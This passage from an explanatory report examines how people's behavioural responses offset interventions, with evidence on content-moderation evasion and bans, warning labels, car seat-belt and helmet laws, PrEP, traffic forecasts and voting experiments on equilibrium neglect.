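The best evidence of decay would come from studies that follow one classifier for months while users adapt to it. A weaker substitute is to test classifiers on vocabulary that wasn't in their training data. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had two people label 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, written between October 2025 and May 2026, according to whether they contained coded language. About 45% did. The researchers tested two older kinds of classifier on posts collected with different keywords from those used in training. These classifiers were right about 68% of the time, not much better than the 55% they would have scored by labelling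 every post as free of coded language.

Large language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek did better, and were right 79% to 82% of the time with a basic prompt and four examples. Adding a description of 11 ways people disguise meaning raised this to 83% or 84%. The idea is that users replace code words faster than they invent new kinds of disguise, so a description of the methods should stay useful longer than a list of words. Even then, the models picked out only 59% to 66% of the individual coded expressions.

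These results suggest that language models are better at handling unfamiliar vocabulary, but some of the vocabulary may have been in their training data, because Firoozfar and colleagues found many of the posts by searching for terms from earlier studies. Nobody in the experiment rewrote a post after a model had caught it, so the 84% figure also doesn't account for users changing their behaviour.

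Platforms often publish a different measure, the share of offending content that they find before users report it. Facebook's *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe* (2019) says that Instagram acted on more than 834,000 pieces of content in the three months after it banned graphic images of self-harm, and found over 77% of them before users reported them. This rate excludes content that Instagram never learned about. If software finds 770 posts and users report another 230, the rate is 77%. If half the posters in each group then learn to evade both, software will find 385 posts and users will report 115, so the rate will still be 77%.

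Facebook presented this as a record of past work, not a prediction, and added that the work "is never done". A company that keeps rewriting its rules and retraining its classifiers presumably expects users to adapt. Even so, a team could still choose between two classifiers by their scores on old posts, and there is little public evidence about how teams choose. It would be better to train classifiers on posts from earlier months and score them on later ones, or to pay people to try to get past them, which security researchers call an adaptive attack.

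### What happened after Reddit closed two forums

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, most of which users run. In the summer of 2015, Reddit closed several for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers, and a racist forum with more than 20,000. One school of thought in online community design held that such forums keep bad behaviour contained, which implies that closing them would spread it around the site.

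Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *You Can't Stay Here*, using more than 100 million posts and comments. They matched each of about 25,500 active members of the two forums with a user who had not posted in them but whose account was similar in age, rating from other users and amount of posting. They then compared how often the two groups used hate words before and after the bans.

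The gap between the groups shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. Measured with a broader list of words typical of the forums, it shrank by 82% and 59%. Members of r/fatpeoplehate were also about twice as likely as their matches to stop posting on Reddit (21% against 10%).

Much of the fall was probably the direct effect of the bans, because members had used these words mostly in the forums that Reddit closed. The researchers also checked whether hate speech had moved elsewhere on the site. They identified well over a thousand subreddits where former members had at least doubled their posting, and found no significant increase in hate words from either the newcomers or the existing users. Reddit was prepared for at least one response. When members set up replacement forums, Reddit closed these too or they died out within weeks.

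Chandrasekharan and colleagues took their list of hate words from posts written before the bans, so, like a keyword block, it would have missed any new code words that members adopted afterwards. They also measured only Reddit. At least 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate turned up on Voat, a rival site where the abuse continued, and the researchers concluded that Reddit had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

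### When does moving outweigh shrinking?

A ban makes things worse overall only if the harm that reappears elsewhere is greater than the harm it removed. This happens when the fraction of posts that reappear, multiplied by the harm of each post relative to before, is above 1.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities whose leaders moved them from Reddit to their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most users from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and society for their lack of a partner, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers compared each community's activity on Reddit in the 120 days before Reddit acted with its activity on the new site in the 120 days after, allowing for existing trends.

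Daily posts fell by 55% for the Trump community and 73% for the Incels. The researchers measured toxicity with Google software that rates how rude or disrespectful a post is, and applied it to posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets, such as "leftists" or "feminism". The toxic share of these posts rose by about 42% in the Trump community and did not change significantly among the Incels. If those changes applied to all posts, the results would be roughly as follows.

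| Community | Posts that reappeared | Toxicity compared with before | Offset share | Rise in toxicity that would cancel the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 45% | 1.42 | 0.64 | 122% |
| r/Incels | 27% | 1 | 0.27 | 270% |

On this count, both measures reduced total toxic posting, though users' response offset almost two-thirds of the benefit in the Trump community. The true offset could be larger, because the researchers followed each community to only one new site. After Reddit banned r/Incels, for example, another subreddit, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular until Reddit banned it too.

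The rise in toxicity can't be explained only by the angriest people being more likely to move. Among Trump supporters who kept the same username on both sites and posted something toxic on each, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32%. But users who kept their names typically posted about 40% less than before, which counts against the fear that the move would energise a dedicated core.

Counting toxic posts may be the wrong way to measure harm. A small group that organises harassment could do more damage than a large one that trades insults, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the link between online toxicity and real-world harm is still unclear. But fewer strangers come across a separate website than a popular subreddit, and both communities attracted fewer newcomers after they moved. The researchers therefore recommend that if platforms ban a community, they do it early, while it has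 fewer members to take elsewhere. In both cases the leaders had discussed moving before Reddit acted, and r/The_Donald had a backup site ready.

Results from four communities can't show what usually happens. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, by Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, describes the evidence on community bans as partial and mixed.

### Labels that make other headlines look true

After the 2016 American election, Facebook began marking some false stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Researchers already worried that a warning might backfire by making people defend a claim that suited their politics. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found no sign of this, but they did find that putting warnings on some false headlines makes the headlines without warnings seem more believable. To their knowledge, nobody had raised this possibility before.

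This can be rational. Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines and expects half of them to be false. Fact-checkers have checked 40 of the headlines, made no mistakes and put warnings on the 20 false ones they found. Of the 80 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so the reader should give an unmarked headline a 62.5% chance of being true instead of 50%. That is correct on average, but it makes the 30 false headlines that nobody checked more convincing.

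In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw Facebook's warning on half of the false headlines, while others saw no warnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of marked headlines by about 0.03 and raised the perceived accuracy of unmarked ones by about 0.01. Because equal numbers of false headlines were marked and unmarked, the increase offset about a third of the reduction.

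In the second experiment, which used a bold "FALSE" stamp, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, they considered sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. The overall rate for false headlines fell to about 21%, so the stamps still helped, with an offset share of about 0.16.

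If both effects stayed the same size regardless of coverage, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news. The second effect should shrink when stamps are rare, though, because a missing stamp is then weak evidence that a story is true. The experiment may also have exaggerated this effect, because the researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, far more than they could manage on a real platform.

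Facebook's designers could hardly have found this response in earlier research, because nobody had described it, though a small trial that included unmarked headlines might have revealed it. Pennycook and colleagues found that when they also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the unmarked ones no longer gained credibility, because readers could tell that nobody had checked them. But this approach requires fact-checkers to spend time confirming true stories.

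Crowd-written notes could also lead readers to trust posts that have no note. X lets volunteers write notes on misleading posts and displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Facebook and Instagram have done the same in the United States since 2025. A post may therefore lack a note because it is true, because nobody has examined it, or because raters still disagree. Readers who understand this have little reason to trust a post because it has no note, but in the first Pennycook experiment about a fifth of those asked thought that headlines without a warning had passed a check.

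## Is the error systematic, or do experts err in both directions?

Experts err in both directions. Engineers and planners have left out behavioural responses that mattered, but economists and health officials have expected responses that proved small or never came. The five cases so far can't show which mistake is more common, because each became well known partly for the response it provoked. Judging whether the error is systematic also requires examining false alarms and whole sets of forecasts not chosen for their failures.

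### The study that found no benefit from safer cars

The best-known claim that people cancel out the benefit of a safety fix comes from Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American car-safety rules. From the mid-1960s the federal government made carmakers fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be about 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman used data from before the rules to project how many people would have died without them, allowing for income, alcohol, speed, young drivers and the cost of accidents. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and accidents that damaged property became more common. He was most sure of the result that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser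 Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

That would be an offset of the whole engineering estimate, but not all of it would be a behavioural response. Peltzman also argued that people would have bought some of the safety equipment without the rules. If so, the engineers had overestimated the rules' direct effect, and drivers' behaviour had a smaller benefit to cancel.

Peltzman's theory, in which drivers trade some of their new safety for speed, doesn't predict how much they will trade. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, arguing that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at it (Vrolix 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). If he is right, the offset share is about 1 for any measure that doesn't change the target. Supporters of the theory point to Sweden, which switched from driving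 on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while the change made drivers nervous, then returned to their old level within about a year. This is good evidence that drivers respond to danger they can feel, but not that they cancel every safety improvement.

Later estimates of the offset were much smaller than Peltzman's. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) used data up to 1981 and allowed for more influences, such as car weight and trucks' share of driving. It found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

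Peltzman no longer defends the 1975 estimate. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would make an undergraduate redo it. He still holds that every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says his critics dispute only the amount.

### What seat-belt laws did

Seat-belt laws allow a better test than the rules Peltzman studied, because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every state between 1983 and 1997. They separated deaths of people in cars from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts don't protect. If belted drivers take more risks, more people outside cars should die. Deaths inside cars fell as belt use rose, and deaths outside them did not change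 significantly.

Some earlier researchers had compared belt use with deaths and concluded that belts made drivers careless. But people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can be high together even if belts don't affect how anyone drives. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. The apparent harm to people outside cars then became insignificant.

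The official forecast was still too high. The government expected 5,536 fewer deaths a year if belt use rose from 68% to 90%, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. The official figure is close to the result of a calculation that assumes people don't change their behaviour. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by about 45%, as crash tests suggest, the rise in use would save about 5,000 of the 35,000 people who died in cars each year.

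A belt law can save fewer lives than expected even if nobody drives differently. Cautious people are more likely to obey the law, and if they also crash less, putting belts on them prevents fewer deaths. So a shortfall of about half or more doesn't prove that careless driving cancelled that much of the benefit. Similarly, most of the missing savings in Illinois homes had causes other than rebound.

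Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, give behaviour a larger role. They point out that seat belts are estimated to reduce deaths by 40% to 60% in crash tests and studies of police reports, but by around 10% in studies of whole states. They blame the gap on researchers ignoring drivers' responses and looking only at people who have crashed. But much of the gap may arise because a law gets only some people to start wearing belts. By Cohen and Einav's figures, about 30% of people wore belts where no law required it, and a strictly enforced law raised this by about 22 percentage points. If belts are 45% effective, such a law should cut deaths in cars by about 11%.

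The measured effect is not far below that. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws allowing police to stop unbelted drivers cut deaths in cars by 5% to 9%, with little sign of more deaths outside cars. A few versions of the analysis did show an increase, mostly those that gave populous states more weight, so a small behavioural response remains possible.

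Even the studies that support compensation tend to find more lives saved than lost. William Evans and John Graham, whose 1991 study Vrolix reviews, found that belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%, but that in states with weaker enforcement, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%. Cohen and Einav count about 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside them. If deaths inside fell by 8% and deaths outside rose by 10%, belts would save 2,800 people and drivers' extra risk-taking would kill 500, an offset share of about 0.18. That is small in total, but the added deaths would be among people the belts don't protect.

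### Racing drivers and cyclists

Racing drivers seem to compensate clearly for safer cars, and they have an obvious incentive because risky driving wins races. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, took more risks as their cars became safer. But total injuries still fell, according to Jayski's *Study* (2007), a racing-news report on the paper.

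*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) examines a restraint that protects a driver's head and neck in a crash. According to a passage quoted by Econlib, serious injuries almost disappeared after NASCAR made the restraint compulsory, while the number of accidents per race rose. Anyone who counted only accidents would have called the restraint a failure. But even among professional racing drivers, the behavioural response didn't come close to cancelling the protection.

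Cyclists show less sign of compensating. In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether people ride more dangerously in a helmet. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, people with helmets rode more safely. This count weights weak and strong studies equally, and careful riders may be more likely to wear helmets. Still, a large effect would probably have shown up in more than two of the 23 studies.

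The best-known contrary evidence is a laboratory experiment, reported in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016). Volunteers were told they were testing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a task unrelated to cycling. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. This mechanism differs from Peltzman's, since a helmet couldn't protect anyone from losing in the task. The experiment is also only weak evidence of how people ride in traffic.

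Claims about helmets have also spread further than the evidence justified. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) argues that one experiment drew a false conclusion and that other researchers then cited it uncritically.

Opponents of compulsory helmets also fear that people will stop cycling. A Cochrane review of the medical evidence found no randomised trials of helmet laws. Five studies with comparison groups pointed to a benefit, but they measured head injuries and helmet use, not how much people cycled. Head injuries could have fallen partly because fewer people were cycling, and those who stopped would also lose the exercise.

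### The responses that people feared from vaccines, masks and HIV drugs

Vaccines against HPV, the sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer, became available in 2006. Some parents, politicians and religious conservatives worried that vaccinating girls of 11 or 12 would encourage them to have sex. Leah Smith and colleagues tested this in Ontario, which began offering the vaccine in schools in 2007. They used the health records of about 260,000 girls to compare those born just too early for the programme with those born just late enough to qualify. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike. In 2015 the researchers reported no increase in pregnancies or sexually transmitted infections.

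The fear that the HPV vaccine would encourage sex was a false alarm, though mostly not one that doctors raised. In 2007 the Texas legislature overturned the governor's order requiring the vaccine for girls entering sixth grade. Opponents said the vaccine would encourage sex, but they also objected to its cost, its novelty and the state's interference with parents' decisions. The fear of a behavioural response may have helped delay vaccination, but there is no way to say how much.

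Health officials treated a behavioural response to face masks as a reason for caution before anyone had measured it. In April 2020 the World Health Organization warned that masks could give healthy people a false sense of security and lead them to neglect handwashing and distancing. It didn't advise governments to encourage general mask-wearing until June. This concern was only part of the reason, since evidence that masks worked was thin and hospitals were short of them.

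The evidence on masks is mixed. As described earlier, people who chose to wear masks outdoors kept further from others. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) think choice explains this. They compare it with a study in which two groups of delivery drivers met the same safety target, but only the drivers who had chosen the target also began to use their seat belts and turn signals more.

People may have responded differently when governments required masks. Youpei Yan and colleagues used smartphone location data to study American mask orders, and reported in 2021 that people under an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home. They went out more, especially to restaurants, where they had to take their masks off to eat. Businesses were reopening at around the same time, which may explain some of those outings.

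The fear was better founded for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug taken to prevent HIV infection. Doctors and campaigners worried that its users would give up condoms. In 2018, Michael Traeger and colleagues pooled 17 studies of gay and bisexual men and found that condom use fell in many of the studies. The odds of a rectal chlamydia infection were about 59% higher after men started the drug. Some of this increase may come from more frequent testing, which is a routine part of PrEP care.

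But the behavioural response did little to weaken the drug's protection against HIV. In PROUD, an English trial with 544 participants, researchers gave half of them the drug immediately and the rest after a year. Participants knew which group they were in, so they could change their behaviour. The first group had 86% fewer HIV infections. On that estimate, the offset share was at most 0.14, by the same reasoning as for penicillin and syphilis. The groups did not differ detectably in other sexually transmitted infections, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference.

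Expectations of risk compensation may have kept people from getting PrEP. In a study published in 2014, Sarah Calabrese and colleagues asked 102 medical students about a fictional patient who wanted the drug. Students who thought the patient would have more unprotected sex were less willing to prescribe it, and students expected this more of a black patient than of a white one. *Give PrEP a chance* argues that researchers should move on from the term "risk compensation". Dropping the term would be a pity if it stopped researchers from measuring a real rise in other infections, but a doctor who refuses to prescribe PrEP because of such a rise leaves the patient exposed to HIV as well.

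### Did the fear of compensation repeal any laws?

The idea has had some influence on campaigns against safety laws, but it is hard to find a repeal caused by it alone. Motorcycle helmets are the largest case. After 1966 the American government threatened to withhold highway money from states without helmet laws, and by 1975 nearly every state had one. Congress removed the threat in 1976, and within a few years about half of the states had repealed or weakened their laws. Motorcyclists mainly argued that the choice should be theirs. Some also said that helmets cause accidents by blocking sight and sound, but that is a claim about a side effect, not about riders taking more risks.

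Thomas Dee's 2009 estimates suggest that the repeals led to more deaths. Dee compared two people on the same motorcycle, one with a helmet and one without, and found that a helmet cuts the risk of death in a crash by about 34%. He also estimated that state helmet laws cut motorcyclists' deaths by about 27%. If helmets had led riders to take many more risks, the laws would have saved far fewer lives than the 34% figure implied.

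Critics made the compensation argument more directly against seat-belt laws. In 2007 the British geographer John Adams called, unsuccessfully, for the repeal of Britain's law, arguing that it makes drivers less careful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, told its readers not to believe such critics until they produced "credible evidence that people compensate for safety". Adams replied in *Myth Inflation* that he had published such evidence long before.

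### When do people compensate?

People respond strongly to some measures and hardly at all to others, so it would help to predict which. In a lecture in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund asked when people "use up" the safety they gain. Vrolix sets out Hedlund's answer as four conditions. People must notice the measure. It must affect them, by making a task easier or making them feel safer. They must have a motive to behave differently, and they must be free to do so. If any of these is missing, Hedlund expects little or no compensation.

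These conditions fit the health cases fairly well. A girl who gets the HPV vaccine at 12 may have forgotten it by 16, and fear of HPV was probably never what kept teenagers from having sex. A man on PrEP takes a pill so that sex will be less dangerous, and he can decide whether to use a condom. The conditions also help explain the results on belts and brakes. A driver feels better brakes every time the car slows, and psychologists predicted in 1938 that drivers would respond by braking later. A belt gives no such feedback until a crash, and most people stop noticing it after a few weeks.

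People may still notice when a safety measure is missing. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib, recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his seven-year-old daughter asked to unbuckle and fetch a book from the back. He let her, slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely. Most people can remember doing something similar, which makes the theory of risk compensation easy to believe. But a few minutes of extra care while a child is unbuckled doesn't tell us how much less careful people are when everyone is wearing a belt.

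Of the five cases, highways meet all four conditions. Drivers can see that a road is faster, it saves them time, they have places to go, and nobody stops them. Drivers of efficient cars are free to travel further, but most Americans already drive nearly as much as they want to, so their motive is weaker and the rebound is modest. Levees usually meet all four conditions, though the freedom to respond varies. In Winona the bluffs left developers little room to build, and a strict zoning law could have the same effect elsewhere.

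Content moderation fits too, since people who want to post banned material notice a filter and have a strong reason to get round it, though their freedom to do so varies. Users got past Instagram's blocked hashtags by changing the spelling, but on Reddit the forums created to replace banned ones soon closed or died out.

Hedlund's conditions are about people, so they don't apply to the selection of resistant bacteria. They could apply to doctors and patients who use antibiotics more freely because the drugs are effective.

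The four conditions predict whether a response is likely, but not how large it will be. They are also easy to fit to a result that is already known. For example, racing drivers compensated for a neck restraint that gives no more feedback than a seat belt does. Their unusually strong motive could explain this, but predicting it in advance would have been better evidence for the conditions. Even so, checking the conditions takes only a few minutes, and would have flagged road-widening as a likely problem and the HPV vaccine as an unlikely one.

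### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Suppose engineers introduce 100 safety fixes, and people respond strongly to ten of them in ways the engineers didn't account for. Anyone looking for examples will find those ten, because researchers write papers about them. The ten look like a pattern, even though the engineers' assumption was good enough for the other 90. The five cases in this report have the same selection problem. A reviewer who collected only false alarms, where experts predicted a behavioural response that didn't happen, could make experts seem to worry too much about behaviour.

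One remedy is to take every forecast of a given kind and compare it with what happened. Evans's survey for Science Serving Society did something like this for road safety and found the whole range of responses, but it covered measures that researchers had already thought worth studying.

In a broader study of American regulations in 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and safety at work. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. But for rules from the main federal agencies, they had overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution or risk removed about as often as they had underestimated it. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than regulators had expected.

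One reason was that some firms didn't fully comply. Another was that regulators had misjudged how much pollution or danger there would be without the rule, which is unrelated to how anyone responded to it. Assuming that every firm will obey is a mistake about behaviour, but a firm that ignores a rule is different from a driver who speeds up because of better brakes, and the totals don't distinguish between them.

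Some behavioural responses that regulators failed to predict made rules work better. When a rule gave firms a financial incentive to cut pollution, such as tradable permits, regulators consistently overestimated the cost of each unit removed because firms found cheaper methods that the forecasts hadn't included. Failing to predict how people will adapt can therefore make a policy look worse than it is, as well as better.

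The study also has a selection problem, because it covers 28 rules that somebody had gone back to assess, and most rules never get such a check.

### What traffic forecasts can show

Samples are much larger for roads, because agencies count cars anyway. In a 2005 paper, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. On 183 roads, traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast. On 27 railways, passenger numbers were on average 51% lower than forecast. The railway errors were so lopsided that Flyvbjerg suspected some promoters of exaggerating on purpose.

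The road figure is what one would expect if planners had left out induced travel, but a newer and larger comparison found an average error in the opposite direction. Greg Erhardt, Jawad Hoque and colleagues pooled 1,291 road projects for an American research programme in 2020 and found that traffic was about 6% lower than forecast on average. The typical forecast was off by about 17% in one direction or the other. Planners therefore make large errors, but they don't reliably predict too little traffic on new roads.

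Neither result shows whether planners underweight induced travel. Traffic on a new road also depends on population, incomes and fuel prices, and an error in forecasting any of these can hide the omission of induced travel. More importantly, the estimated benefit of a road depends on two traffic forecasts, one with the road and one without it, and researchers can usually check only the first against traffic counts.

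Suppose planners expect 50,000 cars a day on a road whether or not they widen it. They widen it, and 50,000 cars come. If only 43,000 would have come without the new lane, the planners missed 7,000 induced trips and overestimated the congestion the lane was meant to relieve, even though their forecast for the widened road was correct.

Morten Nicolaisen and Petter Næss looked for this second error in 2015. They examined 35 road projects in Denmark and England where they could compare the traffic forecast if nothing was done with the actual traffic before any work took place. Traffic tended to be lower than planners had predicted. The sample is small, and planners may also have misjudged economic growth. Still, this comparison bears most directly on behaviour, and it suggests that planners assumed traffic would grow whether or not the road had room for it.

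### Models that assume too much adaptation

Economists who estimate the cost of climate change can make the opposite mistake. Their models often assume that people adapt in whatever way earns them the most, within the limits of money and technology. For a New Zealand case study in *Climate change costs more than we think*, Gawith, Hodge and colleagues (2020) collected evidence on what limits people's willingness to change and built it into a simulation. Simulated profits were about a third lower than when everyone made the best possible choice.

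An error of a third is large, though it comes from one case and from comparing two simulations, not from comparing a forecast with real profits. The case also weakens the claim that experts generally forget about behaviour, because these economists put behaviour at the centre of their models and assumed too much of it. Like highway planners who hold the table of trips fixed, they chose an assumption that is easy to calculate with and didn't check it against what people do.

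### How systematic is the error?

The table puts the five cases side by side.

| Case | Did anyone know of the response? | Was it in the calculation? | Was its size right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency | Yes, from 1865 | In American car rules, yes; in early efficiency forecasts, often not | Plausible for cars; unsettled for whole economies |
| Levees | Yes, by 1891 | Engineers counted what newcomers would produce but not their flood losses | Nobody had measured it |
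| Highways | Yes, by 1947 | Often not, or only in part | Probably too small where agencies gave a figure |
| Antibiotics | Yes, by 1945 | Seldom in decisions to prescribe or approve a drug | Some experts relied on new drugs for too long |
| Content moderation | Evasion, yes; the effect of warning labels on other posts, no | Not in the figures that platforms publish | Unknown |

In all five cases somebody knew about the main response early on, so ignorance is a poor general explanation. The most common failure was to leave a known response out of the calculation or count only part of it. That error has a predictable direction, because leaving out a response that weakens a fix makes the fix look too good unless another mistake cancels the error. American fuel-economy rules are the main exception.

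The evidence doesn't support the claim that technical experts in general underestimate how people will respond. Peltzman overestimated the response to car-safety rules, the World Health Organization worried about a response to masks that it hadn't measured, and economists have overestimated how much people adapt to climate change. Nobody has separately measured the response to each fix in a complete set of safety fixes, so we don't know how often experts make either error.

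Evidence from highways, levees and low-tar cigarettes still supports a narrower version of the claim. When a profession's standard method assumes that behaviour won't change, its forecasts tend to overstate the benefits of an intervention, and this can continue for decades after its own members have pointed out the problem.

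## Why do trained people reason as if behaviour will stay fixed?

Trained people reason this way partly because people in general underestimate how much others will change their behaviour. They make this mistake even in a game with two players and two moves, and a good education doesn't reliably prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from students and voters, so it is less certain how far this explains engineers' forecasts.

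In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five sources of unanticipated consequences. Two are failures of thought: ignorance, and errors such as assuming that what worked before will work again. Two come from people's motives. They may want an immediate result too badly to consider what follows, or hold values that require an act whatever its consequences. The fifth is that a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts, though in that case people are responding to the forecast rather than to the fix.

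Ignorance explains little in the five cases. Error is a better candidate, and economists have found a way to study it in the laboratory.

### Voting for the worse game

Real policies are so complicated that it is hard to prove someone has misjudged one. In *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2017) therefore gave people a policy choice with a known right answer. They had 768 students at Berkeley and Brown play in pairs for points worth a third of a dollar each. Each player chose between cooperating and defecting, labelled only "1" and "2".

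Most of the students began with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting even though both would do better if neither did. After five rounds, those in the voting groups chose whether to play the next five with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. They saw the payoffs of both games side by side and could take as long as they liked to decide.

| Your move | Other player's move | Your points without the tax | Your points with the tax |
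|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 11 | 7 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax lowers the payoff in every row, so everyone would lose if they kept playing as before. But it also changes the best move. Without the tax, defecting earns 2 points more whatever the other player does, so both players should defect and get 5 points each. With the tax, cooperating earns 1 point more, so both should cooperate and get 8 each. A fixed-behaviour forecast would be that two defecting players each lose 4 points to the tax. Each would actually gain 3 overall, because they also gain 1 point from changing their own move and 6 from the other player's change.

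The students mostly played this way. In groups where a computer picked the game at random, they cooperated 92% of the time with the tax and 16% without it. Yet 53.6% of the 528 students who voted chose the game without the tax.

Another version of the experiment resembles a safety fix that backfires. 120 students began with the taxed game and voted on whether to switch to the untaxed one. If everyone kept cooperating, the switch would raise each player's payoff from 8 to 9. Once both players defect, the payoff falls to 5, an offset share of 4. Half of these students voted to switch. Attachment to the familiar game can't explain their votes, because it would have led them to keep the taxed game, which was the better one.

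Before learning the result of the vote, many of the students also estimated how often people would cooperate in each game, and could earn money for accuracy. Those who had started without the tax expected it to raise cooperation by 35 percentage points on average, but the actual difference was 76. Those who had started with the tax expected a difference of 30 points, but it was 63. Both groups expected only about half of the real response. The error was large enough to change which vote looked best to many of them, because a player who always picks the best move should want the tax only if it will raise other people's cooperation by more than 50 points.

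The students who voted against the tax expected it to change behaviour, but underestimated by how much. On average they predicted about 20 percentage points more cooperation with the tax than without it. This counts against a simple theory in which people choose their own best move but treat the other player as if they chose at random. Someone who reasoned that way would also vote against the tax, because they would expect to average 8 points without it and 5 with it, but they would expect the same amount of cooperation in both games.

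### Do the beliefs cause the votes?

Dal Bó and colleagues ran a further experiment with 192 students to rule out the possibility that people might vote carelessly and then report whatever beliefs would justify their vote. They fixed each student's moves and replaced the other player with a computer that cooperated as often as earlier groups had. They then showed half of the students results from earlier groups that had cooperated 50% of the time in both games, and the other half results from groups that had cooperated 17% of the time without the tax and 83% with it.

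The students who saw no difference expected the tax to raise cooperation by about 20 points, and 76% of them voted against it. Those who saw the large difference expected a rise of about 36 points, and just under 42% voted against it. The researchers chose at random who saw which results, so this is good evidence that beliefs about other people's behaviour affect votes. The size of the effect is less certain. A 16-point change in beliefs moved the vote by 34 points, several times more than one would predict from the ordinary correlation between beliefs and votes, perhaps because people report their beliefs imprecisely.

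Experience helped some people. When 120 students voted again before each of the last five rounds, support for the worse game fell from 51% to 28%. About three-quarters of those who still supported it in the final vote had played the better game, and most of that group had seen enough extra cooperation to justify switching. A highway planner learns much more slowly, because the extra traffic from a new lane takes years to build up.

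### A reform that voters can support without foresight

If people oppose a good reform because they underestimate how others will adjust, a reform that is attractive even if nobody adjusts should win more votes. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti tested this in Valencia with the same prisoner's dilemma in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (2026). They never used the word "tax", which might put voters off. Even so, only 27.5% of the 120 participants who were offered the taxed game voted for it.

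Another 120 participants could vote for a "priority" reform instead. If one player cooperated and the other defected, 8 points moved from the defector to the cooperator. A voter who expected the other player to keep defecting could now expect 11 points from cooperating, compared with 5 under the old rules. If both cooperated, no points were transferred and each earned 9. This reform won 70% of the vote.

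Some countries use a similar incentive for organ donation by moving registered donors up the waiting list. People who doubt that others will register have a strong reason to register themselves. If everyone registers, nobody has an advantage in the queue, but there are more organs.

The rise from 27.5% to 70% overstates the effect of the prize alone, because the winning reform also dropped the tax. When Ghidoni and colleagues kept the tax and added a smaller prize, support was 41.7%. This comparison is cleaner because two cooperating players earned 8 points with or without the prize. Many who still preferred the old game overestimated how much people would cooperate under its rules, so they overrated the old game as well as underrating the reform.

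People also seem to underestimate responses to real policies. *Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility* reports a survey of residents of six American metropolitan areas about congestion pricing, which charges people for driving on busy roads. Respondents underestimated how much the charge would reduce traffic, and the more pessimistic ones tended to oppose it. Offering compensation if traffic stayed heavy increased support.

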